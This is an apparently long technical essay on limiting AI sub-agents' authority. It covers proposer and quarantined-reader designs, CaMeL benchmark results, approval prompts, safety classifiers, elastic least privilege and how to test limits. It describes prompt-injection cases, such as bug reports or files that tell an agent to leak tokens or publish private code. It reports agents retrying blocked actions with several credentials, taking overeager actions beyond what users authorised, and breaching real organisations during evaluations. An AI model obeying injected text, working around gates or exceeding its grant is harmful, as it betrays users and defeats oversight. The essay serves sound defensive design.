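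Which files the editor can write to matters as much as how many. A build script is only one file, but whatever the editor writes there will run as a command on the next build.

### Proposers and the bug report example

A proposer sub-agent has no write access. It returns a request, which a separate program checks and carries out. The program holds the password or access token for writing, so the model never needs it. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses this design under the name "safe outputs".

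Suppose a public project wants to sort its incoming bug reports, which anyone on the internet can write, under five labels: "crash", "wrong result", "slow", "documentation" and "unclear".

1. The harness starts a fresh run with the text of one report and a description of the labels. The run has no tools.
2. The run returns one label.
3. A program compares the answer with the list. If it doesn't match any label exactly, the program uses "unclear".
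4. The program applies the label to the report from step 1. It has no code for doing anything else.

Suppose a stranger files a report containing an instruction to close every other report and publish the project's access token. The run can't do either, because it has no tools and was never given the token. Even if the model tries to comply, the only result is a wrong label on the stranger's report.

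This depends on the program taking the report's number from its own records, because a model that returned both a number and a label could mislabel any report in the project. It also depends on the labels being harmless. If the project automatically closes anything labelled "duplicate", adding that label to the list would let injected text close a report.

A choice among five labels carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information. A 200-token summary drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could carry up to 200 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 3,300 bits. A summary in ordinary English carries much less than that, but still far more than a label.

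When a sub-agent can return only one of five labels, its builder can work out what happens for each one, which isn't possible for every summary it might write. Adding four levels of severity and twelve parts of the program gives 240 combinations, or about 7.9 bits, which a script can still test. Adding a free-text field for the model's reasons would undo this if another model with tools read it. The number of bits doesn't measure harm, since a single yes or no could approve a large payment.

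But the label leaves out most of the report's contents, so a maintainer who wants to know how to reproduce the crash still has to read the report.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a related design for handling user requests, called the action selector. A customer-service model chooses from a fixed set of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never sees what the action returns. Willison explains that such an agent can't read an email or retrieve a web page, so text in those places can't influence it.

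### Quarantined readers

Many tasks require a model to do more with untrusted text than label it. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) considers an assistant that updates a to-do list from an email. If another email told the assistant to delete all the user's mail, it might do so if it had the tools. He proposes splitting the work between a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools.

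The privileged model has to use what the quarantined model finds without reading it. An ordinary program, the orchestrator, makes this possible. Suppose the user wants to send a price list to the address given in a customer's message:

1. The privileged model asks for the address in the message.
2. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address.
3. The orchestrator stores the address under a name such as $VAR and gives the privileged model only the name.
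4. The privileged model requests an email to $VAR with the price list attached.
5. The orchestrator replaces $VAR with the address and sends the email.

The privileged model never sees the message, so the message cannot give it instructions or change which actions it chooses. The message can still change the values used in those actions. For example, it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the system will then send the price list there.

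A harness can also let the privileged model read the value in a strict format instead of hiding it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for a coding agent that needs to use an unfamiliar library. A quarantined model turns the library's documentation into a list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and the coding agent sees only that list. The researchers think an injected instruction is unlikely to survive a strict enough format. But 30 letters, digits and underscores can carry about 179 bits, enough for a short phrase, so this restriction is much weaker than limiting the output to five labels. The coding agent also loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

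A harness can also remove text from the context once the model has used it, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call context minimisation. For example, a medical chatbot could turn a patient's message into a query for a doctor, then delete the message before a model words the doctor's answer. The patient's text can no longer distort the answer, but the answer also can't address anything the query left out.

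### One run per document

When one model run reads many documents, a malicious document could affect how the model judges the rest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues avoid this by giving each document to a separate run without tools and combining the answers afterwards. They call this the map-reduce pattern, after a method for processing large datasets.

In one example, an agent finds the month's invoices in a folder and emails them to the accounting department. Each model run reads one file and reports whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its own run to label it an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same result by uploading a fake invoice. It can't change the answer for any other file. This protection holds only if the model that writes the email attaches the chosen files without reading them. If it reads them, malicious text could influence a model that has an email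 tool.

It is safest to have an ordinary program combine the sub-agents' answers, for example by counting them or sorting scores. If a model combines them, the harness should restrict the answers to a format such as numbers.

Separate runs can't detect connections between documents, such as two invoices that charge for the same work or a payment reminder that refers to an invoice in another file. A program could catch the duplicate charge if the builder had planned ahead and made every run also return the invoice number and amount.

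Separate runs aren't necessarily expensive. Suppose there are 40 documents of 2,000 tokens each, and the instructions take another 1,000. Leaving out the models' own output, the input would be:

| Design | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with a 90% discount for cached text |
| :- | -: | -: |
| All documents in one request | 81,000 | 81,000 |
| One run per document | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| One run that opens one document per turn | 1,680,000 | 240,900 |

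The last design involves so much reading because the harness resends all the earlier documents at every turn. The figure for separate runs would fall further if they could share a cached copy of the instructions.

### Planning before reading

In plan-then-execute designs, a model writes the full list of steps before the agent reads any outside text. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send the day's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan has one call that reads today's calendar and one that sends an email to John's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email.

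Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, divide the work between a planner and an executor. The executor can be a smaller model or an ordinary program. They expect this to save money because the expensive planner runs only once or a few times. They also recommend giving the executor only the tools for the current step. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the executor has a calculator during the first step and can't send email until the second. An optional verifier, which may be a person or another model, can inspect the plan before the executor carries it out.

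An agent that follows its plan exactly can still pass on corrupted data. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a company report from a website and emails the summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the website could use it to put a phishing message in the email.

Fixed plans are also rigid. If the calendar entry contains only the words "see attached", the plan has no step for opening the attachment. The agent could make a new plan, but if the planner reads the calendar entry first, text from outsiders can influence the new steps. Telling the planner only that a step failed would be safer, but that often won't be enough to fix the plan.

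The planner's first prompt may already contain text from an attacker. *PACE* (2026) considers systems in which the planner receives descriptions of files and tools that an attacker may have written. A builder therefore needs to check what goes into the first prompt as well as what the tools return.

When a background run has a fixed job, the builder can write the plan as ordinary code, so that no text the model reads can change it. Barbaste and colleagues mention Agentless, which fixes bugs in a set sequence: it finds the fault, repairs it and checks the repair. It was competitive with free-running agents on SWE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of the SWE-Bench bug-fixing benchmark. This suggests that a fixed sequence need not reduce success when tasks are similar.

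### CaMeL and its results

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a fixed plan with a quarantined reader. Willison says it turns the user's request into steps in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs to make sure data goes only where it should. He says this addresses a flaw in his own two-model design.

To handle the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", the privileged model writes a program that reads the meeting notes, has a quarantined model extract the document's name, finds the document and emails it to Bob. A malicious sentence in the notes might cause the quarantined model to return the name of a confidential document instead. If separating the two models were the only protection, the orchestrator would send that document. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, so it can stop the email if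 Bob isn't allowed to receive the document.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also reports that Progent, which checks individual calls without separating the planner from the reader, reduced success from 79.4% to 76.3% in a revised evaluation. Both results suggest that these defenses reduce task success modestly.

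Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a much larger one in a later test, reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They ran CaMeL with newer models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with CaMeL's data checks off and on. They also tested their own agent, Randori.

| System | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
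| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

With only 16 different tasks, the confidence intervals for task success extend about 20 points or more in each direction. The 77% also covers all of AgentDojo, while these results come from one part of it, so the two don't contradict each other. But TypeGuard, which enforces comparable rules, shows a similar fall. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo with its rules off and 8 with them on, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers note that many of the tasks need data flows "that no secure policy would admit".

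In this test, separating planning from reading stopped nearly all the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the planned program would never use. Even with the data checks off, only 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded. Turning the checks on stopped those 5 but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. Many builders would reject that tradeoff for an agent that sorts notes, though perhaps not for one that moves money. The benchmark probably understates the value of the checks because it uses nine fixed attacks, and an attacker who knew the plan could target the values it leaves open.

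Randori does better by allowing exceptions. The program the model writes in advance can endorse specific untrusted data, such as the payment details in a bill the user has asked the agent to pay. Randori also runs the program on simulated data first, so it can correct mistakes before the program reads anything from outside. Without endorsements, the success rate fell from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

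In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Knowing where the data came from doesn't help, because the user asked the agent to trust that file. Blocking the endorsement stops the attack but also makes the legitimate task impossible, so a person would have to check the payment.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* may overstate CaMeL's security by calling it provable. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's tracking loses a value's restrictions, and they point out that it has no proof comparable to their computer-checked one. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents tacit, an alternative that checks the program's code before it runs, whereas CaMeL tracks data while the program runs. According to Garby and colleagues, tacit resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across AgentDojo's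 four settings.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the model has to write a program instead of a short tool call. The delay usually matters less in a background run than in a conversation where somebody is waiting for the reply.

### Coordinators limited to named workers

A coordinator divides a task among sub-agents and combines their results. In Claude Code, a user can run a whole session as a coordinator and list the sub-agent types it may start, such as "worker" and "researcher". An attempt to start any other type fails. The list has no effect when it appears in a sub-agent's own file.

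Limiting which sub-agents a coordinator can start doesn't limit what it tells them to do, so a coordinator can have a worker edit files that the coordinator can't edit itself. A sub-agent's file can also connect the sub-agent to an MCP server that the main conversation can't use. This is a good way to keep a browser's tools out of the coordinator's context, but the coordinator can still ask the sub-agent to act in the browser.

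Restricting which sub-agents a coordinator can start is more effective when those sub-agents have narrow permissions. A coordinator that can start only a read-only explorer and an editor limited to the documentation folder can do little harm through them. However, Anthropic's example coordinator also has a shell, which gives it considerable authority of its own.

### The report as a channel back to the parent run

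A report can carry injected text into the parent run, which is why Claude Code scans it first. The scan makes two kinds of change:

- It inserts a backslash into text that imitates the harness's own output, such as a false system reminder or a label that marks a new speaker. The parent run then sees ordinary text rather than what looks like a new message.
- It adds a warning line at the top if the report contains an imitation reminder or mentions permission settings, such as the mode that skips approval prompts.

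The scan never removes or rewords anything. It would add the warning to an honest report about how to configure permissions, but not to a plain sentence that recommends a harmful command, because that sentence doesn't imitate anything or mention a setting.

The header marking a report as lacking the user's authority works only if the parent run's model takes it into account, so it is closer to an instruction than to a limit. The enforced protection comes afterwards, when any tool call resulting from the report must still pass the session's permission checks and sandbox. A message from an agent also cannot count as the user's approval or change a sub-agent's permissions.

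These rules leave a weakness when a parent run passes information along, because a sub-agent treats messages from its parent run as normal directions for its task. If a researcher's report contains an injected instruction and the coordinator copies it into a worker's task message, the worker receives it as a direction from the coordinator. The worker's own limits then determine how much harm the worker can do.

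A stricter report format reduces the risk at its source. An explorer could return only file paths and line numbers, and the harness could reject any path that doesn't exist. In a project with 4,000 files, each path would carry at most 12 bits of information. However, an attacker may have chosen some of the file names, and the parent run loses the explanation of how the files fit together. The format suits questions such as where a function is defined much better than questions about why a design is slow.

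Short reports also save space in the parent run's context. Anthropic warns that detailed results from many sub-agents can take up much of that context, which is the problem sub-agents were supposed to solve.

### A fresh context or a fork

A sub-agent with a fresh context can't leak a password from the earlier conversation unless it finds the password somewhere else. Misleading text that the parent run read earlier doesn't affect it either. In Claude Code, a fresh sub-agent doesn't load the main conversation's memory notes, so a bad note reaches it only if the parent run passes the note on or the sub-agent opens the file.

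The drawback is that the sub-agent has only the information in its task message and starting files. If the user rejected a certain library early in the conversation and the parent run leaves this out of the task message, the sub-agent may build its whole solution on that library. A fork would inherit the record of the rejection, but it would also inherit the passwords, the misleading text and all the parent run's tools.

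Anthropic says that a fork costs less than a fresh sub-agent for tasks that need the same context, thanks to the prompt cache. It gives no figures, but a rough calculation shows when this is true. Suppose the conversation has C tokens, cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, and each run takes T turns. A fresh run has to load F tokens of instructions and files in its first turn. Leaving out what the runs add later, the two cost the same when

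0.1CT = F + 0.1F(T − 1), or F = CT/(T + 9).

For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, F is about 18,000 for a run of 2 turns and 53,000 for a run of 10. A fresh run of 10 turns is therefore cheaper unless it has to load more than about half as many tokens as the conversation contains. Anthropic's claim holds for tasks that need most of the context, but not for a sub-agent that needs only three files from a long session.

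The task usually matters more than the price when choosing whether a sub-agent starts fresh or forks the conversation. A quarantined reader has to start fresh, because a fork would put private information in the same context as text from strangers. A run that drafts tests for an hour of code changes benefits from a fork, which includes the programmer's reasons for the changes. For questions about the conversation, Claude Code's /btw command is a middle option. It answers from the existing context but has no tools, and its answer doesn't enter the history, so it can change almost nothing.

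### Authority that several runs hold together

As with the leaks through a parent run described earlier, narrow sub-agents can do together what none of them could do alone. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review of each agent's permissions misses this. He draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another if the first can influence the second, either through a direct message or by writing something that the second reads. If A(V) is the set of actions that agent V may take, the effective autonomy of agent U is

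E(U) = the union of A(V) for U itself and every agent V that the arrows lead to from U.

Suppose a researcher sub-agent can only read web pages, a publisher sub-agent can only post to the company's website, and their parent run can only read private files and start sub-agents. No single run has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. But the researcher reports to the parent, which writes the publisher's task, so the researcher's effective autonomy includes reading private files and posting them.

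Parisel keeps the graph manageable by leaving out arrows between agents whose actions are close together in the organisation. He places every resource in a tree of departments and teams. If the smallest unit that contains two resources is at depth D, their distance is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitivity. In his example, a finance resource and an engineering resource are 0.219 apart, while two resources within the same finance team are 0.014 apart. A threshold of 0.219 keeps the arrow in the first case and drops it in the second. The measure suits a large company better than one programmer's computer, where a private file and a public web page may belong to the same project. It also doesn't distinguish reading a database from deleting it, because two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

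Parisel also covers agents that can approve an action but can't carry it out. In his example, one agent writes the evidence for a request, and another reads it and decides whether to release what the first asked for. The first agent can't approve anything, but it can influence the decision through the evidence it writes. A proposer has the same influence if a model checks its requests and reads its reasons. A program that checks requests by comparing a label with a list does not have this weakness.

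His condition for least autonomy requires that every arrow be on an approved list, that no agent's effective autonomy extend across too much of the organisation, and that no group of agents combine authority that policy keeps separate. He presents the graph as a conservative way to find arrangements that need review, not as evidence that an attack would succeed.

The graph may be too conservative for sub-agents. It treats direct communication as two-way, since a returned result can influence whoever asked for it, and it doesn't account for how much a message can carry. Sub-agents that report to the same parent run could therefore all have the same effective autonomy, whether they return a label or a long summary. A builder could refine the graph by counting only what the receiver can do with each possible message. The sub-agent that reads bug reports sends its answer to a program that can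 only apply one of five labels to one report, so the sub-agent's effective autonomy would be those five actions. If it sent free text to a parent run with a shell, its effective autonomy would include everything the shell can do.

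## When a limit is too tight or not in force

Builders choose most limits before a run starts, so some runs will need more authority than they have. Suppose a background sub-agent has to update a library that a project uses. It can edit the project's files and run the tests, but its sandbox has no network access, so it can't download the new version. The harness can refuse the download and let the run continue, end the run with a report, ask the parent run, ask the user, let a second model decide, or allow network access for this one step.

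A limit can also fail because the harness never applies it, even though its author believes it is in force. This is harder to notice than a limit that is too tight, because a run without a limit usually looks the same as a run that stays within one.

### Refusing the call or ending the run

If the harness blocks the download and returns a reason, the sub-agent may find a permitted alternative, such as a copy of the new version already on the disk. The run gets no extra permissions, and nobody has to be present.

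When there is no safe alternative, the run may waste turns or look for an unsafe one. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with a gate, a program that blocks destructive requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of these, an agent tried seven times, using several credentials, before stopping and truthfully reporting that the gate had blocked it.

Limiting the number of refusals therefore makes sense. Claude Code does this in auto mode, where a classifier model reviews the agent's calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness stops the agent after 3 blocked calls in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user what to do. If the session has no user to ask, the harness ends the process.

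Ending the run at the first refusal is better when any substitute would be worse than no result. The sub-agent could report that its edits are ready but untested because the harness refused the download, and the parent run could take over. However, a user who started the run in the evening would then have no result in the morning. Stopping early may also leave files half changed, as a turn limit can.

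### Asking the parent run

Asking the parent run works well when the sub-agent lacks information, such as which version of a library to install. The parent run can answer within seconds and has more information about the task than the sub-agent. If the parent run has network access, it can also download the library.

But the parent run may share the sub-agent's mistake. Surapani and colleagues argue that an agent shouldn't be trusted to make decisions just because it directs other agents, and that authority should trace back to a person who delegated it. So a parent run can reasonably pass on authority that it already has and the task needs, but it shouldn't be able to approve anything new. This is consistent with Claude Code's rule that a message from an agent never counts as the user's approval.

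### Asking the user

A user may know things that no program can check, such as whether a colleague still needs an old branch. But a background sub-agent that prompts the user has to wait for an answer, which could take all night.

An answer can also grant much more than the user intended. Suppose the library sub-agent needs one download, and the user, tired of its prompts, allows the install command for the rest of the session. Every other run in the session can then install packages without asking, and a package can run its own code when it is installed.

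An approval prompt may not give the user enough information. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A list of the files that a command would change would be much more useful than the command alone, although the harness can't always identify those files in advance.

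### When approval becomes routine

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same article is better evidence. Through a research vendor, the company had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with an agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers also gave the same commands to the auto-mode classifier. Anthropic published the totals and the number of disagreements, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

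| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 of them, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier's result. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

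These testers weren't working on their own code and would probably have been more careful if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the product. Even so, the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

The value of asking also depends on how many of the prompts are dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. At the testers' average catch rate, a person would have to answer about 7,350 prompts, which would take about ten hours, to stop one dangerous command. If one prompt in 20 were dangerous and the person caught 17% of the dangerous ones, it would take about 118 prompts and ten minutes.

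Sandboxing can reduce the number of prompts because the harness doesn't have to ask about commands that stay inside the boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports an 84% reduction in the company's internal use, which would take a session from 60 prompts to about 10. If attention depends mainly on the number of earlier prompts, the user would stay in the range where the testers caught 17% of dangerous commands rather than 5%. The user would still miss five out of six, so a prompt is a poor main defence even when prompts are rare.

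*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users on the assumption that each prompt makes them more likely to approve the next, and concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones matter. The paper's designs tied each approval to a specific effect and needed an average of only 0.75 prompts per task on AgentDojo. With simulated approvers, they completed all 97 harmless tasks without a false block.

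Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many plan rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a safety concern, but they suggest that users read and think about plans. A user who approves a plan to update the library could approve the download at the same time, before the background run starts.

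Too many prompts can also lead users to remove the limit. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that every method then in production for reducing prompts either let the agent do more without asking or relied on a correctly configured sandbox.

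Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting can replace approving each action only when someone is watching, so it doesn't work for most background runs.

Asking a person is worth the interruption when the question is rare, the action is hard to reverse and the answer depends on something the person knows. When routine test commands trigger repeated prompts, users mostly learn to approve them without reading.

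### Letting a classifier decide

In auto mode, Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project. A classifier reviews most other calls, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's arguments or text on a web page from persuading the classifier to approve a call.

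The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about the calls that the first stage flagged and releases the ones it judges harmless. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First stage | Both stages |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
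| Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The 17% amounts to only about 9 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The second stage misses more dangerous calls but wrongly blocks far fewer safe ones. If the 0.4% false-block rate applied independently to each reviewed call, a run with 100 such calls would still have a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. A wrong block doesn't have to end the run. The harness gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach, so the agent usually loses only one turn.

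The classifier is most useful when a call clearly exceeds the request. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account, which the classifier blocked. A tired user might have approved that role, because it would also have provided the billing data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether guard models can tell the difference by showing them the same operation with and without authorisation. In one part of the test, three models judged both versions correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs.

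Sub-agents make consent harder to judge. Inside a sub-agent, the parent run's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any task can look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the parent run delegates a task, while the user's own request is still available for comparison. The classifier runs again when the sub-agent finishes, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the report.

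The evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment with testers. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve actions themselves. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article by Machine Heart, describes a much less favourable result, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing servers and software. The scenarios focused on unclear permission, where the classifier is weakest, so the figure doesn't indicate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work.

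Handing blocked calls back to a person may also fail to stop them. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, or 85%. They might have been more careful if the prompt had mentioned the block, but asking a person after repeated blocks may still be no safer than ending the run. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves.

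### Granting authority for one step

The sixth option is to allow network access for the download and remove it afterwards. This lets the sub-agent finish without giving other runs access. But a person, program or model still has to decide whether to allow the download, and even brief access may be enough to do harm.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a proposal from October 2026, develops this idea in detail. Its main example is the GitHub token described earlier, which gives an agent far more tools than it needs to summarise one repository's issues. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough for the summary, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

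Under elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of authority. It can request more, up to a maximum set by its owner, and receives each addition as a lease that expires. While the agent holds extra authority, it draws on a budget that refills over time. When the budget reaches zero, the system withdraws everything above the baseline. A separate rule, called the ceiling, forbids certain combinations regardless of the budget.

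The cost per minute is

s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …),

where each w is the power of one lease, such as 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and each h is a surcharge for repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination that the session already has, then s = 1/(1 − φ). In the example, the forbidden combination is the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, namely untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

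The build fix would go like this:

1. The agent can already read public issues, which are untrusted input, so it has one of the three properties and s is 1.5. It leases the right to read the code, which costs 1.5 units per minute.
2. After six minutes, it has found the fault and requests write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so s rises to 3. Reading and writing would cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, but the surcharge raises this to about 14.
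3. Six minutes later, the agent has saved the fix and gives up both leases. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent had leased both rights for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units. The agent sees how many units each option uses before it chooses, so it has a reason to read first and ask for write access later.

In a second example, a planted instruction directs the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another. The system then combines the agent's remaining requests into one question to the owner, who sees that the agent is requesting access to 22 private repositories to summarise some issues. When the agent tries to publish the code, the ceiling blocks it because the session has already handled untrusted text and private data. The block remains after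 the leases expire, since the agent's context may still contain the code.

These numbers come from a short simulation with invented settings, and nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to the prices. The guarantees require every credential to pass through the system that issues leases. The ceiling would block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. Because a leak can take seconds, the proposal recommends that harmful actions that can't be undone fall under the ceiling or need approval each time.

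Most background runs with a fixed job don't need anything so elaborate. For the library update, an ordinary program could download the requested version from an approved source and give the file to the sub-agent, which would have no network access.

### Settings that have no effect

A limit that is set but not in force can be worse than no limit, because the builder may rely on it and give the run more access. One cause is a misspelt field name, which can remove a turn limit or a tool list. If an author writes `max_turns` instead of `maxTurns`, the sub-agent runs without a turn limit. The debug log names at most five unrecognised fields per file, according to Anthropic, and few people read it when nothing seems wrong.

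Claude Code can also ignore a correctly spelt setting. Setting a sub-agent's permission mode to `dontAsk` normally makes Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise prompt the user. But if the main conversation is in auto mode, accepts file edits automatically or skips permission checks, the sub-agent runs in that mode instead.

This now happens by default. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322 in November 2026, lists auto as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The stricter mode in the sub-agent's file therefore does nothing in an ordinary session. The file's tool list still applies, so anyone who needs a firm limit should remove the tool instead of relying on the mode.

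Claude Code may also load a different sub-agent file from the one the user intended. A sub-agent defined in a project takes priority over a personal one with the same name, so a looser "code-reviewer" from a downloaded repository may replace a strict personal one. If a formatting mistake makes a file's settings unreadable, Claude Code skips the whole file without reporting it in the session. The parent run might then give the task to the general-purpose sub-agent, which has every tool available to sub-agents.

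A harness could prevent many of these errors by refusing to start a sub-agent whose file contains an unknown field, and by showing the user the limits that actually apply. Until harnesses do this, builders have to check the limits themselves.

### Testing a limit

The best check is to attempt the forbidden act and see whether the harness refuses it. For the database sub-agent described earlier, Anthropic suggests asking it to run an UPDATE statement, which the script should block. A thorough test would have five steps:

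1. Create a target that nobody needs, such as a scratch database with one table.
2. Change the table without the limit, to confirm that the command works.
3. Turn on the limit and have the sub-agent attempt the same change. Run it in the background, and start it from a parent run in the mode that people will really use.
4. Check that the harness recorded a refusal and that the table is unchanged.
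5. Run a query that the limit should allow, to confirm that it isn't too tight.

The fourth step needs both checks because an unchanged table doesn't prove that the limit worked; the model may not have tried to change it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, agents without a gate and with neutral instructions did something forbidden in 4 of 60 runs. At that rate, a builder who forgot to install the gate and watched ten runs would have about a 50% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The experiment avoided this mistake by logging the gate's refusals separately from the requests that reached the target. The agent's seven blocked attempts appeared only in the log of refusals.

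It also helps to send a forbidden call directly to the check, for example by giving the script an UPDATE statement without involving a model. This tests the script's rules every time, even when a model wouldn't have attempted the call. The full test is still necessary, since a working script has no effect if Claude Code skips it because the user hasn't marked the folder as trusted.

Builders should repeat the tests after each update to the harness. For example, auto mode was the starting mode on three plans in August 2026 and on all plans by November. That change could disable a sub-agent's stricter mode even if nobody edited the sub-agent's file.

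The test environment needs working limits too. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how its agents attacked a real company during a security evaluation. Before testing an agent, a builder should confirm that the target is a copy and that the agent can't reach anything else.

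### What to measure

Blocking every call would stop every attack, so the share of attacks stopped means little without the drawbacks. For a background run, the most useful measures are:

| Measure | What to count | What a poor result suggests |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Attacks stopped | Forbidden attempts that the harness refuses | The limit is too loose or not in force |
| False refusals | Necessary calls that the harness refuses | The limit is too tight |
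| User burden | Prompts per task, and the share that people approve | People are approving routine calls |
| Delay | Time that runs spend waiting for a decision | The run needs a decision in advance, or a program that can make it |
| Task success | Tasks finished correctly within the limits | The run lacks something it needs |

When dangerous calls are rare, most of a classifier's blocks can be mistakes even if it blocks only a small share of harmless calls. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 17% of dangerous ones, the error rates that Anthropic reported. Out of 100,000 calls, it would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Nearly five out of six blocks would be mistakes, even though the classifier would be right about more than 99% of calls.

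An average can hide the worst delays. If users answer nine prompts in ten seconds each and the tenth after eight hours, the average wait is about 48 minutes, which is far from any of the actual waits. The share of runs that waited more than, say, ten minutes is more informative. Builders should also record the delay that the checks themselves add. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions a possible small increase in cost and response time but gives no figures.

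*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes a test of whether an enforced limit helps more than information alone. It would compare agents under four conditions: no information about privileges, an instruction to prefer low privilege, visible costs without enforcement, and visible costs with an enforced budget. The test would measure how often the agents choose overly powerful tools, how many tasks they complete, and how much extra authority they hold and for how long. If agents do as well with visible costs alone as with the enforced budget, the budget adds little in ordinary use, although it would still matter when an injected instruction takes control of the agent.
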